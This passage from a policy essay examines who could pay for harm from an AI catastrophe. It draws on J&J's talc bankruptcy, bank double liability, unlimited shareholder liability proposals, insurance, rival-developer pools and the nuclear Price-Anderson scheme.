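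J&J used a Texas law that allows a company to divide itself in two. One new company received the profitable brands, including Tylenol and Band-Aid. The other, LTL Management, received the talc claims, along with about $6 million in cash and a royalty business worth $367 million. Two days later LTL filed for bankruptcy.

LTL also received a funding agreement that let it demand cash from J&J or the new consumer company to pay talc claims, up to the value of the consumer business, which LTL put at $61.5 billion. The limit could rise with that value but could not fall below its starting level. The agreement set few conditions and did not require LTL to repay the money.

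LTL's bankruptcy case failed because the agreement was so generous. In the Third Circuit's *In re LTL Management* (2023), Judge Thomas Ambro explained that only a company in financial distress can use Chapter 11. LTL was not in distress, because it could draw on a parent with a top credit rating, $31 billion in cash and securities, and a market value of over $400 billion. Talc claims had cost $4.5 billion in more than five years, less than 7.5% of the sum promised. Ambro compared the agreement to "an ATM disguised as a contract" and ordered the lower court to dismiss the case.

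This meant the victims could go on suing in ordinary courts, but it also gave a parent that wanted its subsidiary in bankruptcy a reason to weaken its promise. On April 4, 2023, Judge Michael Kaplan dismissed LTL's first bankruptcy case, and about two hours later LTL filed another. LTL and J&J had agreed to end the 2021 agreement and replace it (Kaplan, 2023, *In re LTL Management*).

Under the new terms, J&J would pay only to fund a settlement trust as part of a bankruptcy plan. Outside bankruptcy, LTL could rely only on the former consumer company, now called HoldCo. HoldCo had handed its consumer business to another part of J&J three months earlier, a transfer that Kaplan considered unrelated to the bankruptcies. This reduced LTL's cover to about $30 billion. According to a second *In re LTL Management* (Ambro, 2024), LTL's chief legal officer admitted that LTL had accepted less in order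 to "resolve the concerns" behind the first dismissal. LTL also argued that the old agreement might no longer have been enforceable.

LTL proposed an $8.9 billion trust, backed by law firms representing about 58,000 claimants. Judge Kaplan dismissed the second bankruptcy case too, because LTL was still not in financial distress. LTL's own worst-case estimate put talc liabilities at $21 billion, less than the $22.3 billion HoldCo could raise in a forced sale. The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2024, and a third bankruptcy attempt, by another J&J subsidiary, failed in Texas in 2025.

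J&J's original promise came to about 15% of its market value and twice its cash. It was about twice the size of EDF's reserve for nuclear clean-up, the largest of the assurances compared earlier. J&J could promise so much because it did not have to set any money aside. Alphabet was worth $4 trillion in January 2026, and 15% of that would be $600 billion.

However, J&J had made its promise to LTL, not to the victims. LTL's staff were all J&J employees, so J&J in effect controlled both sides of the contract and could rewrite it. In this respect the agreement was more like a keep-well letter than a guarantee. An AI company's guarantor should make its promise to a regulator or an independent trustee, who would have to agree to any change.

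The guarantor can also transfer its assets. HoldCo still existed in April 2023, but it no longer held much of its former business. A regulator should therefore get the guarantee from the parent at the top of the group, and require that parent to obtain the regulator's consent before splitting up or transferring a large part of its assets.

Courts can sometimes undo the surrender of a guarantee. In a footnote to the first ruling, the Third Circuit noted that creditors might challenge LTL if it gave up its funding rights for too little and this made it insolvent. LTL then gave up about half of its cover, but Kaplan found that it could still pay even its worst-case claims, which would have made that challenge harder.

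### Who stands behind each developer

Some frontier developers are part of a rich company, while others have rich minority investors.

| Developer | Parent or main investors | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's parent | 100% |
| Meta's AI division | Meta | Part of the same company |
| xAI | SpaceX | 100% |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | 27% |
| | OpenAI Foundation | 26% |
| | SoftBank | About 11% at the end of 2025 |
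| Anthropic | Google | About 14% in early 2025 |
| | Amazon | A large minority stake |

People harmed by a Meta model could already sue Meta, so a guarantee from Meta would add nothing at first. The guarantee would matter if Meta later moved its AI work into a separate company with few assets, as Johnson & Johnson did with its talc liabilities. The same applies to Google, which offers DeepMind's Gemini models under its own name. A regulator could ask Alphabet and SpaceX for guarantees now, while they have no particular reason to refuse.

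OpenAI and Anthropic would gain more from a guarantee, because their investors have money that victims could not otherwise reach. The OpenAI Foundation is an exception, since nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI shares. The value of a SoftBank guarantee would also depend heavily on the value of OpenAI. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have large businesses outside AI, although their shares would probably fall too after a serious AI disaster.

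The seven technology companies that invested in Anthropic in November are less promising guarantors. EconoTimes reports that they bought about 313 million shares, which is less than 2% of the company. Google, one of the seven, already had a much larger stake, but Nvidia or Micron would have little reason to risk tens of billions of dollars for a small fraction of Anthropic's profits.

### What an investor would want in return

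An investor would first want a fee. If there is a 1% chance each year that victims will call on a $50 billion guarantee, the investor expects to lose $0.5 billion a year. It would probably charge more, because it would have to pay at a bad time and its own lenders might worry about the guarantee. Even a 2% fee would come to $1 billion a year, a quarter of the $4 billion that a cash bond of the same size would cost Anthropic under the earlier assumptions. The fee could take the form of cheaper shares or a larger computing contract.

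Like a surety, the investor would want the developer to reimburse it for any payout, and might ask for collateral. If Anthropic pledged $50 billion of its cash to Google in return for a $50 billion guarantee, the guarantee would add no money for victims. A regulator should limit such collateral, or let the guarantor recover its money only after victims have been paid.

Finally, the investor would want some say over safety. Suppose Microsoft guarantees $100 billion of OpenAI's liabilities, and releasing a model early would raise OpenAI's value by $10 billion but add a five-percentage-point chance that Microsoft has to pay the full guarantee. Microsoft's share of the gain would be $2.7 billion and its expected loss $5 billion, even before counting any fall in the value of its OpenAI shares, so it would oppose the release. OpenAI's other shareholders would gain $7.3 billion and pay none of the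 guarantee, so they might favour it.

If Microsoft owned all of OpenAI, it would gain $10 billion from the release and might approve it. A minority investor that guarantees a developer can therefore be more cautious than an owner. But Microsoft could not stop the release by itself, because the Foundation appoints OpenAI's board. The contract would have to give Microsoft a veto, or let it raise the fee or suspend computing when OpenAI took more risk.

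Google and Amazon supply Anthropic's computers, so they can see roughly how much computing it uses, but not whether a model has passed its safety tests. They also profit when Anthropic trains and sells more models, so a pause could cost them sales as well as lower the value of their shares in Anthropic. Google also competes with Anthropic. If it could inspect unreleased Claude models and delay them, it could use safety as an excuse to slow down a rival. An independent inspector who told Google only the level of risk would reduce this problem.

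Britain's competition authority concluded in 2024 that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. A guarantee that gave Google a veto might change that conclusion, so competition authorities would need to approve it.

### When a liable lender makes a firm safer

Economists have studied a similar question about banks, which may have to pay for harm caused by their borrowers. If a bank can observe how careful a firm is, it can charge careless firms more for loans. A firm then saves money by being careful, even if the harm would exceed its assets.

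The AI company with $250 billion in the earlier example turned down a $1 billion safety measure because cutting the yearly chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points saved it only $0.25 billion. Suppose a guarantor covers the next $750 billion of harm for a fair fee. If the guarantor can see that the company has adopted the measure, it can cut the fee by $0.75 billion a year. Together, the two savings equal the cost of the measure. With a larger guarantee, the company would adopt the measure even if total coverage were still far below the full $2 trillion of harm.

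If the guarantor cannot observe how careful the company is, the guarantee can make the company less careful. Rohan Pitchford showed in 1995 that full lender liability can cause more accidents for this reason. The lender charges every borrower more to cover its possible losses. The borrower pays the extra amount if it avoids an accident, but not if an accident bankrupts it, so avoiding an accident is worth less to the owner. Shavell treats this as equivalent to the effect of insurance premiums described earlier.

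How much this matters depends on the risk. At a 1% chance of disaster, a fair fee for the $750 billion guarantee would be $7.5 billion a year, which would reduce what the company has to lose by 3%, from $250 billion to $242.5 billion. At a 20% chance, the fee would be $150 billion, leaving the company only $100 billion to lose. Pitchford's effect is therefore a small drawback for rare catastrophes, but it could still discourage care at a developer with so little money that even a modest fee would take a large part of it.

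The higher cost of capital may be a bigger problem. Marcel Boyer and Jean-Jacques Laffont found in 1997 that a bank that cannot properly observe a firm's care or profits should often bear only part of the liability. A bank that bore all of it might refuse to finance projects that were worth their risks. James Boyd and Daniel Ingberman studied the effects of extending liability to other business partners, such as customers and suppliers, in the same year. Those partners may change whom they deal with and how they organise production, which can make extended liability expensive.

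Pitchford also considered minimum asset requirements, which can lead owners to put more capital into a firm and so take more care. This is a reason to combine a guarantee with a bond funded by the developer. The developer's bond would pay first, and the guarantee would cover losses beyond the bond, up to a fixed limit.

### Investors' retreat to arm's length

The main objection to making investors liable is that they can stop being the kind of investor the law covers. Companies reacted in a similar way to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which in effect removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills in American waters. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) collects press reports of their responses. Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would ship less oil to the United States in vessels they owned or managed. Some refiners began taking ownership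 of oil only when it reached their plants. A Texas trader offered to own the oil during the voyage, and so bear the liability, for at least 10 cents a barrel.

Some shippers also prepared to put each tanker into a separate company. Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading with the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Most of those years came before the act, so the act cannot explain the whole increase. Brooks's study, mentioned earlier, suggests the opposite effect. Greater liability does not always drive rich companies away, but it gives them a reason to look for ways to avoid it.

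In 1990 a federal appeals court suggested that a lender could be liable under the Superfund law if it was able to influence how a borrower disposed of waste. Banks complained that they could no longer safely lend to businesses that handled hazardous materials, or supervise the ones they had already lent to. In 1996 Congress protected lenders that did not take part in managing a site. This made lending safer for banks, but it also rewarded them for staying out of decisions about waste.

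AI investors already limit their control over developers, for instance by holding non-voting shares in Anthropic. If a law made every investor with more than 10% of a developer liable for its disasters, Google could reduce its stake to 9.9%, or sell all its shares and keep its computing contracts. Either way, it would still profit from Anthropic's growth, but victims could not collect damages from it, and it would have less reason to care about Anthropic's safety.

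A regulator can make retreat harder by requiring the developer to show, before training a model above some level of capability, that it has a guarantee of a certain size from any provider. Google could still refuse, but Anthropic would then have to find another guarantor or post more of its own money before it could continue. The rule would favour developers that belong to rich companies. Alphabet could sign for Google DeepMind at almost no cost, while a new company might have to give a large investor a veto and a share of its profits. Allowing a cash bond or a group of smaller guarantors instead would give independent developers more choice.

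The law would also have to let guarantors oversee safety without risking extra liability. *Bestfoods* concerned toxic waste and does not settle who is liable for AI. But if courts took a similar approach, an investor could safely approve budgets but might become directly liable for far more than it had guaranteed if it decided which safeguards a model needed. A statute could provide that inspecting a model or vetoing its release would not increase a guarantor's liability beyond the agreed limit. Without that protection, an investor's lawyers might advise it to learn as little as possible about the models after signing the guarantee.

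## Making shareholders pay beyond what they invested

A guarantee binds only the investors who sign it. A law could instead weaken limited liability, so that every shareholder of an AI company has to pay when the company cannot. American bank shareholders were subject to a similar rule for about 70 years.

### Double liability at American banks

Under the National Bank Acts of the 1860s, shareholders of a failed national bank lost their shares and could also owe up to the shares' par value, a fixed sum printed on the certificate. The Heritage Foundation's *Reducing Banks’ Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability* explains that someone who owned a $100 share might have to pay another $100. By 1910, 31 states had this double liability for their own banks. Colorado had triple liability, and California set no limit.

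When a national bank failed, the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal official, appointed a receiver to sell its assets. If the sale did not raise enough to pay the bank's debts, the Comptroller charged shareholders a percentage of their shares' par value, and the receiver sued those who refused to pay. Under a 60% charge, the owner of ten $100 shares owed $600, whether or not the other shareholders paid. From 1913, people who had sold their shares in the 60 days before the failure still had to pay if the buyer could not.

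The legal scholars Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller found in 1992 that receivers of national banks had collected $68.4 million from shareholders between 1865 and 1934, about half of what the receivers had demanded and equal to 28.3% of creditors' total losses. Shareholders' liability also gave them a reason to close a weak bank while it could still repay its depositors, because they then owed nothing extra.

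Double liability lost support during the Great Depression. Thousands of banks failed, and receivers demanded money from shareholders who had often lost their other savings too. In 1933 Congress set up federal deposit insurance and dropped double liability for newly issued national bank shares. Two years later it let banks end the rule for older shares, and most states followed. Carney notes in *Limited Liability* (1998) that deposit insurance and closer supervision replaced double liability. Nobody insures the public against AI disasters in this way, so that reason for repeal does not apply to AI companies.

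### Whether double liability made banks safer

Economists disagree about how much the rule reduced risk. Benjamin Esty found in 1998 that early twentieth-century banks under stricter liability held fewer risky assets and were less likely to add more when their capital fell. Richard Grossman found in 2001 that double liability made state banks safer in ordinary times, but not during severe and widespread crises.

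Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021), in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, compared about 4,200 state banks of similar size in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. Banks with limited liability got into distress 29% more often than banks whose shareholders were liable for more than they had invested. The result held when they used national banks, which faced the same rules everywhere, to control for other differences between the states.

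In *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*, Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018) compared banks in New York, where state banks had double liability, with banks in New Jersey, where they did not. They found no sign that double liability had made banks less risky before the Depression, but deposits at double-liability banks were less prone to runs. They suggest that depositors who feel protected may watch their bank less closely, which would offset its shareholders' extra caution.

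Both findings could be right. A bank that suffers fewer withdrawals can survive a crisis even if its loans are no safer. If that explains the lower failure rate, the rate is weak evidence about AI, because developers have no depositors to reassure and only the effect on risk-taking would apply to them.

*Double Liability at Early American Banks*, by the economic historian Howard Bodenhorn, finds that banks had more debt relative to their capital after states made shareholders liable for more. Macey and Miller also found higher debt under double liability, as did Grossman. A paper quoted by the economist Arnold Kling attributes this to creditors' confidence that shareholders would repay them. An AI company's lenders might also lend more freely if they could collect from shareholders, so a law should reserve the extra money from shareholders for victims.

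The best evidence that personal liability changes decisions concerns bank managers. In nineteenth-century New England, new marital property laws protected a wife's wealth from her husband's creditors, but only if the couple married after the law passed. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, compared bankers who married before and after these laws. Between 1867 and 1880, banks whose managers had the new protection borrowed more, were slower to admit losses and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. The effects were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most.

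Stricter liability might also have stopped banks from financing useful but risky projects. Koudijs and colleagues looked for this effect in the use of steam power by about 1,000 manufacturing firms. Firms near more bank capital were more likely to use steam, but it made no difference whether the local bankers had the new protection.

### Hansmann and Kraakman's proposal

Double liability still caps what shareholders owe. *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) proposes removing the cap for torts, which are legal wrongs such as injuring someone or poisoning their land. It would keep limited liability towards lenders and suppliers, who can check what a company owns and charge more if it looks weak. Strangers cannot do this before a company injures them. By 1991, asbestos claims had bankrupted 11 major companies. A $1.7 billion trust funded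 by one of them, Johns-Manville, ran out of money after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims.

Each shareholder would owe unpaid damages in proportion to their holding, a rule known as pro rata liability. If a hotel fire caused $200 million more damage than the hotel company could pay, an investor with 5% of the shares would owe $10 million. Under joint and several liability, the usual rule for business partners, victims could demand the whole $200 million from that investor if the others had no money.

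This difference is the basis of their claim that stock markets would survive. Under joint and several liability, a share is riskier for a rich owner than for a poor one, and every owner has to worry about how rich the others are. Under pro rata liability, a share carries the same risk for almost everyone, so it can have a single market price, and investors can still reduce their risk by owning shares in many companies. *Limited liability and shares' pricing* reaches the same conclusion with a standard model of share prices.

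The law would also have to specify which shareholders owe the money, since shares change hands constantly. Hansmann and Kraakman would charge whoever owned the shares at the earliest of three moments: when victims filed their claims, when managers learned that such claims were very likely, or when the company dissolved. Anyone who bought later would owe nothing for that event, so trading could continue. This would work well for an explosion, but if an AI model helped someone start a pandemic, investigators might take months to trace the pandemic to the model, and shareholders who suspected the link could sell in the meantime.

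Hansmann and Kraakman expected most shareholders to be able to pay, because they thought even a catastrophe would rarely leave unpaid damages of more than about five times a company's value. At five times, an investor with 5% of a $100,000 portfolio in the company would owe $25,000. The cost of a $16 trillion pandemic is more than ten times Anthropic's value at the offer price, so the same investor would owe over $50,000, probably while the rest of the portfolio was falling too.

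Most shareholders do not run the company, but Hansmann and Kraakman argue that if they were liable, they would pay less for shares in a dangerous company, and that managers care about the share price. Carney doubts that scattered shareholders would judge such risks well. This doubt is more serious for AI, since even the developers disagree about how dangerous their models are. But shareholders would have a new reason to demand safety information, and liability insurers could sell them the insurers' own assessments.

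### Shareholders whom courts cannot reach

Grundfest (1992), in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability*, replied that shares in dangerous companies would move to people who would never pay. Foreign investors could live in countries that refused to enforce American judgments, and small investors might owe too little to be worth suing. A company could also issue very few ordinary shares and raise most of its money by selling bonds convertible into shares. Investors who could not escape liability would use other financial contracts to get similar returns without owning the shares.

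Hansmann and Kraakman answer in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability* that courts could treat convertible bonds as shares when a company had plainly issued them to avoid liability. Judges had stopped similar schemes under double liability. Congress could make small shareholders who refused to pay what they owed cover the cost of collection. For foreign owners, they suggest that investors whom American courts can reach should own at least 60% of the shares in companies in risky industries, unless the company buys a very large amount of insurance. They admit that the 60% figure is arbitrary.

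*Unlimited Shareholder Liability Through a Procedural Lens* (Alexander, 1992) objected that a single state could not make shareholders pay beyond what they invested. Many of the companies that harm people in Illinois are incorporated in Delaware, and Alexander argued that Delaware law decides what their shareholders owe. She also argued that the Constitution does not let an Illinois court demand money from a Massachusetts investor whose only link to Illinois is a few shares in the company. She accepted that Congress could solve both problems with a federal law.

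Hansmann and Kraakman, in *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*, agree that a federal law would be better but think a state could act alone. They cite two U.S. Supreme Court decisions, from 1901 and 1914, that let California hold shareholders of out-of-state companies liable. In the 1914 case, an Arizona company's charter said that shareholders would not be liable, but the Court held them liable because they had planned for the company to do business in California. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in California, so these cases could matter again, though the Court has since changed its rules on when a state can sue outsiders.

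### California and American Express

From 1849 to 1931, California made shareholders liable without limit for a pro rata share of their company's obligations, including both ordinary debts and injury claims. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that industry still grew there. In 2003, Mark Weinstein studied share prices around the change to limited liability and found no evidence that it had made California companies more valuable. Investors may not have minded the old rule because they rarely expected to pay. Hansmann and Kraakman concede that shareholders seldom faced tort claims in those years. California is therefore better evidence that shares can trade under unlimited liability than that courts can collect billions from shareholders.

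American Express shareholders had unlimited liability until 1965, and the shares traded actively. In 1963, tanks of salad oil that one of its subsidiaries had vouched for turned out to hold mostly water, and lenders who had relied on the oil as collateral lost large sums. American Express shares fell from about $60 to $35. Warren Buffett, who bought a large stake, later recalled that banks' trust departments had panicked because their clients might have to pay the company's debts. American Express settled for about $60 million, and its shareholders did not have to contribute. The episode suggests that big institutions will hold such shares while a claim seems remote and sell quickly when one appears. If they sell before the law fixes who is liable, the shares may end up with the people least able to pay.

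### Charging Anthropic's shareholders $83 a share

Most modern shares have a par value close to zero, so the old bank rule would raise almost nothing from an AI company. A new law could instead charge Anthropic's shareholders up to the offer price of $83 per share if the company could not pay for harm it had caused. The full charge would equal the company's value at that price, $1.5 trillion, or closer to $1.1 trillion without the options and awards that have not yet become shares.

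| Share of the charge collected | Amount | Compared with $125 billion of harm | Compared with $16 trillion of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $150 billion | 1.2 times | 0.9% |
| 25% | $375 billion | 3 times | 2.3% |
| 50% | $750 billion | 6 times | 4.7% |
| 100% | $1.5 trillion | 12 times | 9.4% |

Collecting about 8% of the charge on shareholders would cover the harm from a disaster the size of Hurricane Katrina, even if Anthropic itself had nothing left. Collecting the full charge would cover less than 10% of the harm from a pandemic.

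The charge could still improve the company's decisions. The $250 billion developer in the earlier example refused to pay $1 billion a year to cut the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points. If shareholders expected to pay another $750 billion after a disaster, they and the company would have $1 trillion at stake, and the measure would reduce their expected losses by $1 billion a year, exactly what it costs. Shareholders would expect to pay that much if half the charge were collected, so at any higher collection rate they would want the company to adopt the measure.

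A fall in the share price reduces the value of shares in escrow but not the charge. It does reduce shareholders' ability to pay, though, because many owners of AI companies have little other wealth. Anthropic's founders would owe up to $140 billion on shares that had just become almost worthless, and the OpenAI Foundation would have the same problem. Under a similar charge at OpenAI, Microsoft would owe about $340 billion, and it is one of the few shareholders that could pay a large part of such a bill. AI companies' shareholders would therefore probably pay less than the 50% that bank receivers collected.

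Index funds would be easier to collect from. They own shares in hundreds of companies and must keep a company's shares while it stays in the index. If a fund had 2% of its money in Anthropic at the offer price, an investor with $100,000 in the fund would lose $2,000 on the shares and up to another $2,000 through the fund's liability. The fund would pay by selling other shares, perhaps in a falling market. Under Hansmann and Kraakman's rule, the fund's investors would owe money personally only if the fund could not pay. Fund managers might still press for an index without AI developers, and some savers would choose one. For now, these funds can own only a small part of Anthropic, because the November sales covered about 8% of its shares.

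Grundfest's argument applies most strongly to foreign investors. If the chance of a full charge is 1% a year, an investor who would have to pay expects to lose 83 cents a share each year. At the 12% return used earlier, that makes a share worth about $7 less to this investor than to someone abroad who would never pay. Across the whole company, the difference exceeds $100 billion, enough to justify a lot of effort to move shares to owners who would never pay. If the chance is 0.1% a year, the difference is only about 70 cents a share, which may not justify the effort.

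A 60% rule might not be hard to meet at first. Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, both American, together own 53% of OpenAI. But the Foundation's shares would count towards the 60% even though the Foundation could not pay, so a regulator should also test whether owners have money outside the company. Foreign state investment funds often have large American assets that a court might seize, but a government could treat the seizure as a diplomatic matter.

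### Charging only the people in control

LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, proposes a federal law that would make those who control a business liable without limit for the harm it wrongly causes. The law would not affect ordinary investors. Controllers would have to accept the authority of American courts before their business could operate in the United States. LoPucki lists AI, virus laboratories and climate manipulation among the technologies that could cause ever-larger disasters.

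The proposal avoids most of the objections to Hansmann and Kraakman's plan. According to a summary of LoPucki's article, index funds would owe nothing, and victims could usually collect through one lawsuit instead of thousands. Liability would depend on who controlled the company when the wrong occurred, so a founder could not escape liability by selling shares after a dangerous release.

At Anthropic, the law would probably make the founders liable. They would risk their houses and savings as well as their shares, which would give them a strong reason to be careful, like the New England bankers. But victims would collect little. If the founders' $140 billion of shares kept a tenth of their value, they would have $14 billion plus whatever else they owned. Google DeepMind's controller is Alphabet, which could pay far more. The law might also discourage founders from keeping control, and if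 no one controlled a company, none of its shareholders would be liable.

### A holding company with its own assets

A law could remove the need to pursue shareholders by making them put up the money beforehand. Anat Admati, Peter Conti-Brown and Paul Pfleiderer proposed this for large banks in *Liability Holding Companies* (2012). A holding company would own all of the bank's shares, together with a separate pool of safe or diversified investments. If the bank could not pay its debts, the holding company would have to pay them from the pool. The public would buy shares in the holding company and could lose only what they invested.

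Anthropic's shareholders would exchange their shares for shares in a new holding company. To fund a $150 billion pool, either they would have to contribute about $8.30 a share or the holding company would have to sell new shares. The $150 billion is more than Anthropic raised in November. The pool would give victims as much as the $83-a-share charge would if 10% of it were collected, without any lawsuits against shareholders. The pool's managers should avoid AI companies' shares, for the same reason that a bond should.

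Shareholders, not Anthropic, provide the money, so this arrangement raises the most they can lose, which a self-funded bond does not do. At the 8% yearly cost used earlier, a $150 billion pool would cost $12 billion a year. Admati and her colleagues would consider that estimate too high, because many shareholders already own government securities or other companies' shares and would just hold some of them through the holding company. Extra taxes could make the arrangement more expensive, and founders and employees with little other wealth would have to sell part of their stake to contribute.

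The holding company would also have its own directors, who would lose the pool if the developer caused a disaster. They could demand safety reports and replace managers who took reckless risks. At Anthropic, this would work only if the founders gave their controlling vote to the holding company and did not choose its directors.

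## Outside money in layers: insurance, industry pools, catastrophe bonds and the state

The holding company's $150 billion would still come from people who own part of the developer. Insurers, rival developers, bond investors and taxpayers could add more. None of them would agree to pay for every loss, but each can agree to pay for a layer, meaning the losses between one amount and a higher one.

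### How layers add up

If a layer starts at a and ends at b, and the harm is H, whoever provides the layer pays

min(max(H − a, 0), b − a)

The provider pays nothing until the harm passes *a*, then pays every further dollar until the harm reaches *b*. Insurers call a stack of layers a tower.

Suppose a disaster bankrupts an AI developer, and victims can collect nothing from it beyond the $50 billion bond it has posted. Insurance pays the next $300 million, which CSIS gives as the reported limit of OpenAI's cover. Four rival developers have promised $25 billion each. Catastrophe bonds supply another $5 billion, the most that AI Frontiers expects the whole market for AI catastrophe bonds to reach within a few years, and the government pays the rest. The table applies these layers to Gil Friedman's figures for Hurricane Katrina and for the coronavirus pandemic in the United States.

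| Layer | Losses it covers | Pays after $125 billion of harm | Pays after $16 trillion of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's bond | Up to $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Insurance | $50 billion to $50.3 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Industry pool | $50.3 billion to $150.3 billion | $74.7 billion | $100 billion |
| Catastrophe bonds | $150.3 billion to $155.3 billion | Nothing | $5 billion |
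| Government | Above $155.3 billion | Nothing | About $15.8 trillion |

The tower would cover all of a loss the size of Hurricane Katrina's without taxpayer money, but the government would bear 99% of the cost of a pandemic. Only $5.3 billion of the private money comes from outside the AI industry.

The order in which the layers pay affects safety as well as payment. If the bond pays first, a developer that causes $125 billion of harm loses its entire $50 billion bond. If the industry pool paid first, the developer would lose only $25 billion. Outside money should therefore pay only after the developer's own money runs out, just as insurance pays only after the deductible.

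A higher layer also does not automatically fill a gap in a lower one. If two of the four rivals could not pay after a Katrina-sized disaster, victims would be $24.7 billion short, but the catastrophe-bond investors would owe nothing because the harm would not have reached the $150.3 billion at which they start to pay.

### Insurance

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity to cover an AI catastrophe (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company's present policies also "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Its insurance already did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits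 a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

Businesses that use AI can buy even less cover than the developers. According to CSIS, the specialist insurers that sell AI policies cover each customer for at most $25 million to $50 million. Ordinary business policies often cover AI only because insurers did not think to exclude it, and insurers are now adding exclusions. In 2026, more than 60 insurers asked to exclude AI, and state insurance commissioners have reportedly approved over 80% of such requests.

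Insurers have two main reasons to hold back. First, they cannot tell what a typical AI claim will cost. One airline paid 812 Canadian dollars for its chatbot's mistake, while Anthropic's settlement cost over a million times as much. Second, they fear that a single fault in a popular model could lead thousands of businesses that rely on it to claim at once. Insurance normally works because most customers have no accident in a given year, so their premiums pay for the few who do.

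OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, insurance companies that a business owns and uses to insure itself. A captive might help a developer set money aside, but the money is still the developer's own. Like a self-funded bond, a captive does not raise the maximum amount the developer can lose.

Insurance could still make developers safer if insurers took on more of the risk. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that insurance normally gives a company less reason to be careful because somebody else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers try to counter it by inspecting their customers, charging riskier ones more and refusing claims from those who broke the policy's terms. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

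That is most likely where companies were already taking too little care. Trout thinks frontier developers fit this description because they are judgment-proof, are racing one another and tend to have overconfident founders. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than the company's customers. Customers already punish a company whose product harms them, but they have less reason to avoid one that endangers others.

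Insurers have a mixed record of assessing and reducing risk. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, notes that American nuclear insurers expected about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation. This was roughly right, whereas the estimate in a government report of the time was one in 20,000 years. Insurers also inspect nuclear plants and rate their safety. Cyber insurance has a worse record. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price, enforced security requirements inconsistently and may have encouraged ransomware by paying the ransoms. Trout adds that some insurers' lawyers kept investigators from telling hacked companies what had gone wrong, because a written finding could become evidence of negligence.

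Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, and each could cause an enormous loss. An insurer could therefore study each one closely. But a reactor stays much the same for decades, while AI developers release new models every few months, so an assessment of an AI developer would soon be out of date.

The small amount of cover is a more immediate problem. A safety measure that cuts the yearly chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points saves an insurer with $300 million at stake just $0.3 million a year, so the insurer would not pay for many inspections. Trout therefore recommends requiring developers to insure specifically against catastrophes, through one specialised insurer rather than captives. Ideally, this insurer would be a mutual, owned jointly by the developers. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, although it did not fund the research.

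### Making rival developers pay

Gil Friedman proposes making rivals cover a developer's shortfall. He borrows the idea from state guaranty associations, which make insurers pay the customers of a failed insurer. Each rival's share would depend on its risk, measured by a formula that might include its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. If one of four rivals were rated twice as risky as each of the others, it would pay $40 billion of a $100 billion shortfall and the others would pay $20 billion each.

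Developers would then have a reason to watch one another. They might agree on common safety tests or share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in models. At present, a developer that invents such a tool pays the whole cost, and its rivals can copy it. Under shared liability, it would also gain when a rival used the tool. Gil Friedman would exempt these agreements from competition law if necessary, though a regulator would have to make sure developers did not use them to keep out newcomers.

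The strength of this incentive depends on how much the rivals could owe. If the $250 billion developer in the earlier example adopted the $1 billion safety measure, its rivals would together save only $0.1 billion a year under a $100 billion pool. If they owed the entire remaining $1.75 trillion of harm and could pay it, they would save $1.75 billion a year, so they would gain even if they paid for the measure themselves.

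The rivals would have to agree to split the cost, however. Each of four equal rivals would save about $0.44 billion, so none would pay $1 billion alone, and each would prefer the others to pay. They would also need to know what the developer was doing, and could learn more from a shared inspector than from a competitor that wanted to protect its secrets.

Shared liability could tempt a developer to take more risk, since rival developers would pay for part of the harm. Gil Friedman's simplest answer is an exhaustion threshold, under which rivals pay nothing until the responsible developer has run out of money. That developer would have as much to lose as it does without shared liability. He worries that this could destroy a developer on the verge of a safety breakthrough, or let a less scrupulous company buy its assets. Rivals could instead start paying once damages reach a fixed sum, and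 treat the payment as a loan that the developer must repay. That would keep the developer in business, but its managers would have less to fear from a disaster.

The pool pays only after a court has held a developer liable, as Gil Friedman acknowledges. The developer's rivals would therefore benefit from helping it win the case. They might also be short of money. If governments responded to the disaster by halting all frontier training, OpenAI might be unable to pay its $25 billion, while Alphabet could still draw on its advertising profits.

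### Nuclear operators and California's utilities

American nuclear operators have shared liability in a similar way for decades. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, an operator buys $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. The country has about 95 reactors, so the two layers come to roughly $16.3 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide how to help any remaining victims.

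The operators pay their share only after an accident, in instalments of at most about $25 million per reactor each year, so victims could wait more than six years for the full amount. Nobody knows how well this would work, because no accident has yet used up the first layer. The worst accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million. Damage could also exceed the $16.3 billion limit. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) cite an estimate of more than $240 billion, about 15 times as much, for an attack on nuclear power plants.

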